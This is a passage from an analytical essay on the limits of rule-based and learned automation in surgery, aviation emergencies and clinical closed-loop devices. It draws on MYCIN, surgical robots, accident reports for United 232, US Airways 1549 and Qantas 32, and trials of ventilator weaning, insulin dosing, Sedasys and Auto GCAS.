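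Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, claimed that even the most complex expert systems fell short of true experts wherever anyone could check the quality of the work. MYCIN's results against the Stanford specialists count somewhat against this, although the evaluators disagreed too often to give a firm verdict. Chess, the Dreyfuses' favourite example of intuition, later became a clearer counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining vast numbers of positions and scoring them with criteria that people had largely written by hand. Although Deep Blue was not an expert system like MYCIN, its method had little in common with a grandmaster's intuition.

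Deep Blue had exact rules to work with and could try a move in memory and take it back. A surgical program would lack both advantages, because nobody has exact rules for how inflamed tissue will tear and a surgeon cannot undo a cut. Goldberg's formulas had a similar advantage, since they received each patient as 11 numbers. The Dreyfuses' conclusion is more plausible where no one can fully describe the situation in advance, which is why surgery is a hard test for a rule-based system.

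### Planned cuts

Some surgical work can follow a fixed plan. The ROBODOC robot, which surgeons first used on a patient in 1992, mills a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip. The surgeon makes the difficult judgements before the operation, using a scan to choose the implant and its position. Staff then fix the leg in place, and the machine locates the bone and cuts the planned shape. This works because bone is rigid and keeps the shape it had on the scan.

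Soft tissue stretches and shifts when a surgeon touches it, but in 2022 a robot called STAR performed keyhole surgery on the intestine of a live pig. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, STAR followed a rigid plan and needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled environment. Its developer, Axel Krieger, compared this to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route. STAR shows that an engineered plan can work on soft tissue if people prepare the tissue first, which is more than a strict reading of the Dreyfuses would suggest.

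### Surgery learned from examples

Krieger and his colleagues then built SRT-H, a model trained to imitate surgeons' demonstrations. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two levels. The upper level monitors the operation and gives instructions in ordinary language, and the lower level turns them into movements of the robot's instruments. If a movement goes wrong, the upper level can give a corrective instruction, which may let the robot recover.

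The team tested SRT-H on part of a gallbladder removal, which involved 17 tasks, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting (Iversen, 2025, *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*). The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been used in its training. People gave it only routine help, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*.

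But eight organs is a small sample, as MYCIN's ten meningitis cases were, and a perfect record does not rule out a failure rate as high as three in ten. The organs were also outside a living body, so the robot did not have to cope with breathing or a beating heart.

In September 2026 another group, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul, reported results in live animals in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits, lasting 135 minutes in all. They used the recordings to train a model that turns camera images and instrument positions into the next movements, then tried it on four other rabbits.

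In three of the four rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut through it with an electrosurgical instrument. The surgeon did not touch the instruments during these steps, which took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one of the robot's arms before the model could act, and the team completed the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

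The surgeon still made one important judgement, pressing a key to indicate which of four phases the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the place to cut, or cutting. The model needed this because its input covered only the last fifth of a second, too little to show how far the operation had got. The team had trained a second model to recognise the phase from video, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing.

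In the Dreyfuses' terms, the robot had learned how to move but not how to recognize what the situation required. SRT-H's upper level had learned some of that recognition, but on organs outside the body.

### Do these robots refute the Dreyfuses?

The robot learned how hard to pull on a rabbit's appendix from examples, without anyone having to write rules for it. The Dreyfuses thought people acquire skill in the same way. Kim and colleagues say that existing logic-based methods have difficulty with long operations on variable tissue, though they say the same of conventional learning methods. On the whole, this work supports the Dreyfuses' case against rule-based systems in surgery, but it counts against using the five-stage model to argue that no machine could ever perform surgery.

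The Dreyfuses did not quite argue that themselves. In their 1992 paper they allowed that neural networks, the type of learned model these robots use, might become expert in isolated fields, but they called the practical problems immense. They were particularly worried about how a network would respond to new cases. Two networks can give the same answers on every training case and different answers on a new one, because the training cases do not fully determine the many numbers that training adjusts.

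Yee and colleagues found good evidence that prediction error can be a poor guide to safety. Before operating on live rabbits, they compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 trials each. Two of the designs had almost the same error when predicting the movements in surgeons' recordings, 0.145 and 0.148. The design with the slightly lower error put dangerous strain on the opening through which an instrument enters the body in 14 of its 16 trials, while the other did so in only 3.

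Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed training a network as people train a beginner, first with concepts and then with experience. The Seoul team instead tried many designs, kept the one that performed best and retrained it on live rabbits. The Dreyfuses had complained about researchers who publicise the best of many networks, because that network may have done well on the test cases by luck. The Seoul team then tested its chosen design on a real robot and on new animals. This partly answers the complaint, but four rabbits are too few to answer it fully.

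The rabbit operations still used some explicit rules. Current could flow to the cutting instrument only if five conditions were met, including that its jaws were closed and that a human operator had not blocked the current. The safety limit that stopped the robot in the fourth rabbit was another fixed rule. An engineer may be able to specify when the current must stay off even without being able to write down how to handle an appendix.

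Robots that assist with smaller tasks may need fewer examples. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to do an assistant's part in suturing by grasping, pulling and releasing the thread after each stitch. They collected 160 demonstrations, and their best model completed 92% of the stitches in a trial with a surgeon.

The supply of examples is a serious limit for more complex operations. *SurgVIL* (2026) calls data collection a central bottleneck and tries to use existing surgical videos. Human surgeons also need many cases to become skilled, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition implies, but they can fall back on anatomy and general reasoning when they meet something new. The Seoul model was trained on 135 minutes of recordings from four rabbits, so it had no examples of complications that did not occur in them, just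 as INTERNIST-1 had no information about diseases without a profile.

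## Cases that nobody foresaw

The people who write a rule cannot provide for a case that has never occurred to them. When such a case arises, the program may fail, however good its rules are. This is probably the best argument for keeping a pilot in the cockpit or a surgeon at the table, since a good record on ordinary cases does not show that the program can handle unforeseen ones.

Rule writers can foresee some unusual cases. Tuberculous meningitis is uncommon in California, but MYCIN had rules for it and did better on it than most of the human prescribers in the 1979 test.

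A new combination of familiar features is hard for a rule-based system to handle. One rule may recommend extra fluid for a patient in shock, and another may restrict fluid for a patient with a failing heart. If nobody considered a patient with both, the program's advice depends on how its engine happens to combine two rules that were each written for patients with only one of the conditions.

Sometimes the program has no terms for what matters. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for death. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that if MYCIN were told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the course ended.

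### One case in 10,000

Thirty yes-or-no findings can occur in 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) combinations. A specialist who checked one every second without stopping would need about 34 years to check them all.

A single rule can cover many combinations of findings. RULE545, the meningitis rule, has six conditions. If each were one of 30 yes-or-no findings, the rule would fix six and leave 24 free, so it would apply to 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Its author presumably pictured a few typical patients, and the program applies the rule to all the others. This is usually harmless because most findings are irrelevant to most conclusions, but it goes wrong when one of the 24 findings that the rule ignores matters.

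Suppose one case in 10,000 falls outside the rules and the program gets all of these wrong. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would have one such failure about every 500 working days and might never recognise a pattern. A national service that handles two million cases a year would have 200 failures a year.

A trial of fifty cases would have a 99.5% chance of including none of the failures. Doyle thought it irresponsible to trust an expert system just because its rules looked sensible and it had succeeded on a few dozen cases. He was more willing to extrapolate from thousands of cases, but still considered brittle reasoning a needless extra danger in diagnosing patients or controlling a power plant.

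Whether 200 failures are too many depends partly on how many mistakes practitioners would make. If they make a mistake in one ordinary case out of 1,000, and the program makes none, it prevents about 2,000 mistakes a year. The program would then make far fewer mistakes overall, even if practitioners would have handled all 200 unforeseen cases perfectly. But a mistake in an ordinary case might mean another week of antibiotics, while a single unforeseen failure in flight could kill several hundred people.

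### Why a program may not notice

A brittle system fails abruptly, often without warning, on cases just outside the range its rules cover. According to Doyle, an expert system may solve one case perfectly and fail badly on another that differs only slightly. It may reach no useful tentative conclusion when some information is missing, and it often cannot solve a simpler version of a problem it has just solved. He argues that people are easier to predict because we can imagine what we would do in their place with the same facts.

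The program gives no warning because its engine checks only the conditions written in its rules. If no rule's conditions match the case, the program reaches no conclusion, and its user can at least see that something is wrong. If the conditions do match, the engine applies the rule, whatever else may be true of the patient. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who spent most of his career on this problem, liked to give the example of a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles in a rusty car. The certainty factor doesn't help, because the .75 in RULE545 measures only how strongly its six conditions suggest *E. coli*, and it would still be .75 for a patient whose circumstances the rule's author had never imagined.

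Builders can add checks that reject an age of 200, or that report when no disease in the program's knowledge base accounts for some of the findings. INTERNIST-1 came close to the second kind when it subtracted points for findings that a disease could not explain. Such checks are useful, but they work only on information that somebody can enter in the program's vocabulary, and a nurse who notices something important may find no term for it. Builders also can't write a rule that recognises every unforeseen case, because they would have to know what to look for.

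Randall Davis, who had helped develop MYCIN, conceded at the 1985 panel that rule-based systems are guaranteed to fail occasionally. They rely on rules of thumb, which hold in most cases but not all. This alone is a weak objection to using them, since a surgeon's rules of thumb also fail occasionally.

Terry Winograd, who chaired the panel, was more concerned with what happens before anyone writes a rule. Somebody has to choose the terms in which the program will describe its cases, and Winograd argued that this choice creates a kind of blindness. Whatever the terms leave out does not exist for the program. People also have habitual ways of describing a problem, but a person can notice that the description doesn't fit, step back from it and try another. (Brian Cantwell Smith made a related argument about the gap between a program's model and the world.)

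If Winograd is right, adding rules will not fix brittleness. Even with another thousand rules about antibiotics, MYCIN would have no way to represent a patient dying of cholera. Its builders could add the missing terms, but probably only after someone noticed they were missing.

Accident reports provide a reasonable test of these arguments. Airline crews rely on many stored procedures, and investigators record in detail what happens when no procedure covers the situation. None of the three aircraft below carried an expert system like MYCIN, but people wrote their checklists and warning software in advance, as they do the rules of an expert system.

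### United 232: no procedure

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 carrying 296 people from Denver to Chicago was cruising at 37,000 feet when a large disk in its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of two of its three hydraulic systems, and the third failed when parts mounted on the engine tore away. A DC-10 needs hydraulic pressure to move its control surfaces, so the pilots could no longer steer or raise and lower the nose in the normal way.

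The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), explains that the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too remote to need a procedure. Pilots had trained for the failure of at most two of the three hydraulic systems.

Engines had failed this way before. The NTSB cites 203 cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts broke out of an engine's casing, and about one in eight of these failures seriously damaged the aircraft. The crew's gauges correctly showed no hydraulic pressure. There were already terms for everything that had happened, but nobody had written down what to do when it all happened together.

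The crew first followed the procedures they had. They completed the engine shutdown checklist and switched on a backup hydraulic pump, but the pump had no effect. Meanwhile the aircraft had started to descend in a right turn and did not respond to the controls. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings rolled back towards level. Pilots normally use thrust to control speed and climb, but for the next 44 minutes this crew also used it to steer.

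A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help, and the captain gave him the throttles. He worked them separately, one in each hand, because the damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right. The nose also rose and fell in a cycle of about a minute. A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so he had to correct for where the aircraft would be.

The aircraft reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but touched down at about 215 knots while descending at more than 1,600 feet a minute. Its right wing dropped just before landing, and it broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, including a passenger who died a month later, and 184 survived.

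The NTSB then had other DC-10 pilots fly the same situation in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction or point of touchdown, but controlling everything at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that training would not have helped and that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway. They judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

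This is good evidence for Winograd's claim about people. The captain stopped treating the throttles as a speed control and found another use for them within moments. The autopilot had been flying the aircraft before the failure, but it could do nothing without the control surfaces it shared with the pilots.

However, the flight does not show that only a person could have done the job. In 1995 NASA engineers landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, using a computer program that controlled the aircraft by engine thrust alone. The program could probably have made the minute-long cycle much easier to manage. It did not exist in 1989, because nobody had thought it necessary.

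### US Airways 1549: a procedure for a different height

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how the captain landed the plane on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

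This time the crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but it suited an aircraft at cruising height, with many minutes to restart them. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the aircraft reached only about 3,060 feet. The first officer started the first of the checklist's three parts. Both pilots realised they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart, and they were too low to gain speed by diving.

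A checklist's title can match an emergency exactly even when its steps don't fit. This checklist didn't specify a minimum altitude because it was written for failures at height. An expert system with the same rules would have detected that both engines had failed and begun the procedure, unless somebody had added a condition about altitude. A person can make the same mistake, but these pilots could also see the river and how far away the runways were.

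The crew never completed the checklist, but the captain did start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome because it kept the flight-control software in its normal mode, which protects against a stall, the sudden loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The board also concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

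The protection was useful because the captain had trouble holding his intended speed on the final approach. As a result, the wing met the air at a steep angle, which made it harder to soften the landing, and the aircraft hit the water at a high rate of descent that contributed to the fuselage damage. The captain chose where to land, and software written years earlier guarded against one consequence of his difficulty with speed. We can't infer from either contribution how well the other would have done alone.

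Luck also helped. The NTSB notes that rescuers were close by and that the aircraft carried rafts and other equipment for long flights over water, although this route did not require it.

After the accident, the NTSB asked for a new checklist for the failure of both engines at low altitude. Such a checklist gives later crews or programs a rule for a case that was previously unforeseen. The NTSB also made a more ambitious recommendation, that designers consider the order of critical steps, such as starting the auxiliary power unit, and include exits so that crews do not become "stuck in an inappropriate checklist". But an exit is also a rule. Either its designer specifies when to leave the checklist, and may overlook a reason, or a person has to judge that the checklist isn't working.

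### Qantas 32: too many procedures at once

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of an Airbus A380 that was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found about 650 damaged wires. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) lists faults in several systems, including the hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes and fuel system.

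The A380's monitoring system is the closest thing on these three flights to an expert system. It detects a fault, displays a message and lists the steps to take. The first message was about an overheated turbine, and many more followed. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the initial procedures. At one point a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and when the overheating message returned, it restarted a 30-second wait that the pilots had already begun.

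The procedures were mostly useful, but the system treated each fault as a separate problem. Several messages concerned fuel. The pilots decided to stop moving fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. One of them went into the cabin to look, and a passenger who was also a pilot pointed out a leak on the screen showing the tail camera's view. The crew also kept the aircraft near the airport and tested how it handled before committing to land.

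Planning the landing exposed a flaw in another program. The crew used a laptop to calculate how much runway they needed, entering nine failed systems and the maximum weight at which the A380 may normally land. The program gave "no result" because the distance it calculated was longer than the runway. They tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, 41 tonnes above that limit, and the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

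The program's designers had included a safety margin to allow for differences between pilots. At or below the maximum landing weight, the program applied the margin once for every failed system, but above that weight it applied the margin only once in total. It could therefore wrongly estimate that a heavier aircraft needed less runway. If the margin were 5%, for example, applying it once would lengthen the estimate by 5%, and applying it nine times would lengthen it by 55%. The rule produced cautious estimates in the cases its designers were thinking of, with perhaps one or two failures, but with nine failures it led the program to report that a feasible landing was impossible.

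The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt. The crew then could not shut down one engine. The airport's fire service had no procedure for this, and firefighters stopped the engine with foam about three hours after the landing.

Automation did much of the flying. The captain left the autopilot on while the crew dealt with the messages, which gave them time to think. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, and after the second time, at about 800 feet, he flew by hand. Software also warned him twice that the aircraft was short of energy, and he added thrust. The warnings were correct even though the aircraft was badly damaged.

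Qantas 32 is weaker evidence for improvisation than its reputation might suggest. The ATSB found that the crew followed standard procedures as a competent team. Five pilots were in the cockpit, but the investigators thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the other three. The crew relied on stored procedures and the autopilot for much of the response, but they decided which procedures to distrust.

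The design of the aircraft also helped. Regulators required a predicted rate of no more than one dangerous engine burst per 100 million engine hours, but designers still had to assume that one would happen. They duplicated important systems and kept the duplicates apart. The damage exceeded what the regulators' model predicted, but the A380 remained flyable. Engineers can evidently prepare for some accidents without foreseeing the details, but the crew still had to choose among the options that the spare systems gave them.

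### Experts are surprised too

Davis replied to critics of expert systems that every question people ask about these programs also applies to human experts. Two examples are whether a surgeon knows when a case is beyond her, and whether a doctor who handles one patient well will fail with another who is slightly different. Kahneman and Klein's warning about expert confidence applies to both questions.

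The three flights give some support to Davis, because even excellent crews made mistakes under pressure. The Qantas crew mistook the horn signalling an emergency call from the cabin for another system warning and cancelled it, so they learned about the damage later than they might have. They also entered the wrong weight at first. The captain of US Airways 1549 could not hold his intended speed.

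The three flights are also a biased sample, because people remember them for the crews' success. A set of crashes in which surprised pilots made things worse would give a different impression. To estimate how often people rescue an aircraft in situations the rules don't cover, someone would need to count the failures too, along with the emergencies that crews or automation handled so smoothly that nobody wrote a long report.

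Davis's reply is therefore fair as a demand for equal treatment, but it doesn't show that experts and programs fail equally badly. A doctor who has never treated cholera may choose the wrong antibiotic, but will probably notice that the patient is severely dehydrated and treat that. MYCIN lacked this kind of partial competence outside its field.

### Common sense by hand

Lenat thought that programs could acquire this wider competence if somebody gave them enough everyday knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as statements that a program could reason with, such as "a person cannot be in two places at once". An expert system whose specialist rules ran out could then fall back on general knowledge. The measles program, for instance, could work out that cars do not catch diseases.

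The Cyc project continued for decades. By 2017 its knowledge base contained roughly 25 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, at least 20 times the effort that went into INTERNIST-1. Cyc found some paying customers, but it never came to learn most new knowledge by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would in the 1990s. There also seems to be no published trial in which Cyc made a specialist program reliable on cases outside the program's own rules.

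Cyc could have failed for many reasons, so it doesn't prove the idea impossible. Winograd's argument suggests one of those reasons. Each new statement about everyday life also uses terms that somebody chose in advance, so a larger knowledge base may move the boundary without removing it. Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules, and a current one would have little trouble with McCarthy's cholera patient.

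### Learned models at the edge of their training

Learning from examples does not fully remove brittleness. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, defines brittleness as a failure to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and finds it in learned models as well. In one experiment she describes, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision model classified it as a speed-limit sign. Snow that covers part of a lane marking can cause similar errors in a driverless car.

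She attributes this to a lack of what psychologists call top-down reasoning, in which people use what they expect to see to fill in what they cannot see. A driver can guess where a lane runs under the snow, for example. Cummings arranges driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping between two clear lines takes practised skill, stopping at a stop sign takes a rule, recognising a sign half hidden by leaves takes broader knowledge, and deciding how to respond to several contradictory signs takes an expert's judgement. Rules are useful in the middle of this range, but somebody must first identify which rule applies, as the pilots over New York had to do.

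In another of her examples, a driverless shuttle was behind a lorry that was slowly reversing. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done, but it had no way to do so, and the two collided. Engineers often respond to such failures by collecting more examples, but Cummings doubts that they can ever collect enough. Ripple-down systems have a similar problem, because each exception is added after an error.

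Her evidence is mostly about vision systems from before 2021, and her claim that learned models cannot use context now looks outdated. Current language models reason about unfamiliar situations much better than any model she could have tested. But her warning still applies to a narrower model such as the Seoul appendix robot. When such a model fails, engineers have no rule to check for clues about which other cases will go wrong.

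### Stopping or handing over

A program does not have to solve an unforeseen case if it can detect that something is wrong and stop. A safety limit did this in one of the rabbit operations. MYCIN could also fail to reach a conclusion without directly causing harm, because the doctor was still there. If a program can stop safely, its brittleness may mostly add cost, provided that its checks catch the dangerous cases.

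Qantas 32 shows why the proviso matters. The landing program returned "no result" even though the aircraft could land. The pilots questioned that answer and changed an input. A system acting alone that treated the answer as final might have kept a damaged, leaking aircraft in the air while it looked for a longer runway, even though Singapore's was already 4,000 metres long.

Handing control to a surprised crew is difficult because they may need time to understand what has gone wrong. The A380's autopilot disconnected at 800 feet, but by then the captain had been studying the damaged aircraft for well over an hour. US Airways 1549 was in the air for about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. An aircraft without engine power also keeps descending, so stopping was not an option.

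## Narrow tasks in which rules already act without a person

Hospitals and air forces already let programs act without human approval on some tasks where the designers can anticipate nearly everything that matters. The program measures, decides, acts and then measures again, which engineers call closed-loop control. These cases are the best evidence for replacement because they show what happens when a program acts on a real patient or aircraft, not just what it would have recommended.

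Two of the programs below, one for ventilators and one for insulin, use rules that imitate clinicians' reasoning, as MYCIN did. The others, like autopilots, are control software, so they are evidence only about what rules written in advance can do.

### Taking a patient off a ventilator

A patient who has spent days on a ventilator often cannot stop using it all at once. Staff reduce the machine's help step by step, a process called weaning, and then test whether the patient can breathe alone. Waiting too long exposes the patient to complications from the ventilator, but if staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back.

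SmartCare/PS, a program sold by the German company Dräger, automates the step-by-step part of taking a patient off a ventilator. It grew out of a knowledge-based system that French researchers developed in the 1990s. The program measures the patient's breathing rate, the size of each breath, and the amount of carbon dioxide breathed out. For most adults, the acceptable range is 15 to 30 breaths a minute of at least 300 millilitres each, with carbon dioxide below a set limit. While the patient stays within that range, the program gradually lowers the pressure that assists each breath. If the patient starts to breathe too fast, it raises the pressure again. Once the pressure is low enough, it runs a breathing test. If the patient passes, it displays a message that they may be ready to come off the ventilator.

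SmartCare adjusts the pressure by itself but only advises on removing the tube, the step that is hardest to reverse. A clinician still makes that decision. If the patient stops breathing, a separate backup mode in the ventilator takes over.

The first large trial, which François Lellouche and colleagues published in 2006, was encouraging. *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)*, the protocol for a later Canadian trial, reports that among 144 patients in five European centres, the median time on a ventilator was 6.5 days with SmartCare and 9 days without it, and the median stay in intensive care was 12 days instead of 15.5. Most of the centres already had written weaning protocols, so the trial largely compared SmartCare with staff who had rules of their own. Its advantage may have come from applying its rules every few minutes, day and night, which no nurse with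 other duties can do.

Later trials had mixed results. An Australian trial of 102 patients found no reduction in weaning time or complications. The nurses there were experienced specialists who usually looked after one patient each, which left less delay for a program to remove. *Spontaneous breathing trial reduces mechanical ventilation weaning when compared with SmartCare™ ventilation* (Taniguchi, Timenetsky and colleagues, 2013) found that patients at a São Paulo hospital came off the ventilator faster when staff screened them daily and ran the breathing test themselves.

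*Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) pooled the trials available by September 2013, including eight of SmartCare with 803 patients. SmartCare shortened weaning by about 28% (margin of error 7% to 49%), or nearly seven hours for a patient who would otherwise take 24 hours to wean. Across all the automated systems in the review, results varied widely between trials, and surgical patients showed no benefit.

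The pooled trials do not show clearly whether automation affects the risk of death. The best estimate was 4% more deaths with automation, but the data were compatible with anything from 17% fewer to 31% more. Patients on automated systems were, if anything, slightly less likely to need the tube put back. In one secondary analysis, Rose and colleagues found that automation did better than usual care but not better than staff who followed a written protocol, although the main analysis showed no such difference.

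These trials are good evidence that rules can adjust a ventilator about as well as trained staff, and sometimes better where staff are busy. But nurses and doctors were present in every trial and could take over, so the trials are not evidence that an intensive care unit could run without them.

### Dosing insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin to control their blood sugar, so they have to take it. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives the target range for blood sugar as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. Too little insulin damages the body over years, but too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours, possibly while asleep.

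MD-Logic, which Moshe Phillip, Revital Nimri and others developed in Israel, reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and sets the insulin dose a pump delivers. Its rules imitate how diabetes specialists adjust insulin. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A reading of 175 might count as mostly normal and slightly high, so the dose changes gradually instead of jumping when the reading crosses a threshold.

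In 2013 Phillip's group reported a trial with 56 young people at diabetes camps. Each spent one night with MD-Logic in control and one night with an ordinary pump and sensor. Blood sugar fell below 63 mg/dL in 7 episodes on the MD-Logic nights and 22 on the others. *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use* (Ziegler, Liberman and colleagues, 2015) found that people who used MD-Logic at home for four nights worried less about low blood sugar afterwards.

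In the trial against specialist physicians, Nimri and colleagues tested a different kind of program from the same group, which reviewed patients' data and recommended new pump settings. According to *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a review of diabetes trials, the study randomised 122 people and lasted six months. Patients whose settings came from the program spent about as much time in the target range as those whose physicians adjusted insulin intensively. Because the program only recommended settings, the trial shows that it chose them as well as specialists did, but not that a pump can safely run unchecked for six months.

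In such trials, "as well as" means that any shortfall is smaller than a limit researchers set beforehand. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a trial in type 2 diabetes, set the limit at 6 percentage points. Patients spent 76.4% of the time with glucose in the target range under the program and 73.6% under physicians, and the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 2.7 points. Because the system was AI-assisted, the result is stronger evidence about how well the task suits automation than about rules.

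Insulin dosing is difficult to automate because a dose can't be removed once it is under the skin, where it keeps working for hours, and because the sensor's reading lags behind blood glucose. If the sensor fails, commercial closed-loop pumps generally return to a preset rate, which is reasonably safe for a while but may be wrong for someone who has just eaten or exercised.

### Sedasys and the anaesthetists

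Propofol is a fast-acting drug that makes patients drowsy at low doses. Higher doses make them unconscious and can stop their breathing. In the United States, anaesthesia specialists usually give the drug. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, built a machine called Sedasys so that a nurse and the doctor performing a colonoscopy could give propofol without an anaesthesia specialist.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the machine in detail in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). Sedasys measured blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. For the last of these, a handset vibrated or a voice prompted the patient, who had to squeeze in reply. A clinician chose the dose rate, and the program then applied rules such as these:

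- The initial rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases.
- If blood oxygen fell below 96%, the machine raised the oxygen supply to 8 litres a minute, and at 88% or less to 12.
- If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine suspended the drug, and restarted it at a lower rate after the patient recovered.
- If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

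Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because a doctor had to find the cause. A fainting reflex can lower blood pressure, for example, and less propofol might not be the right treatment for that. The designers automated the response only where a measurement indicated a single cautious action. They also let the machine lower the dose by itself but never raise it. NSF's *Case study*, a US National Science Foundation summary of the product's failure, lists this restriction among the things that limited the product's appeal.

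The main trial enrolled 1,000 patients at eight centres in 2007. Half received propofol from Sedasys, and half the usual sedatives from a nurse. During colonoscopy, blood oxygen dropped below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of the Sedasys patients and 15% of the others. Sedasys patients also recovered faster, but 12 of 496 (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of 504 (1.0%) in the other group. Chance could explain a difference that small, but an unconscious patient may need someone to keep the airway open. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* points out that the machine could not do this.

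The trial compared two drugs as well as two ways of giving them, so it cannot show how much the rules contributed. It also had no group in which an anaesthetist gave the propofol. The clinicians still took an active part, pressing a button for an extra dose in 77% of the Sedasys colonoscopies.

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions, but the agency rejected it in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. The society's members stood to lose work, but the cases of the 12 patients gave its objection some support. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for two procedures in fairly healthy adults, as long as an anaesthesia provider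 was immediately available.

Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in 2016 and denied that safety was the reason. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, attributes the withdrawal mainly to money. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, while an anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000. But the provider billed separately, whereas the clinic had to pay for Sedasys out of its fixed fee for the procedure. A hospital in Seattle had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against the rules. It also doesn't show whether the rules could have worked without an anaesthetist nearby, because the FDA never allowed clinics to try that.

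### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, preoccupied, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if it pulled up at that moment. When that escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the program rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, lists a design rule that the system should act only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it acted sooner, it would interfere with deliberate low flying, and pilots would probably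 switch it off. According to Defence Blog, the pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in crashes of this kind before the end of the year. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that it would save 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet.

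Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and counting a save means judging that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to dispute in some cases. Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested Auto GCAS, describes a trainee who blacked out and survived because the program flew the recovery. The claim in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes has less support. A list of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes the program failed to prevent.

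For those few seconds the trainee's jet had no functioning pilot, so Auto GCAS acted alone. This is probably the clearest case of written rules doing a pilot's job when the pilot could not.

### An automatic landing near Denver

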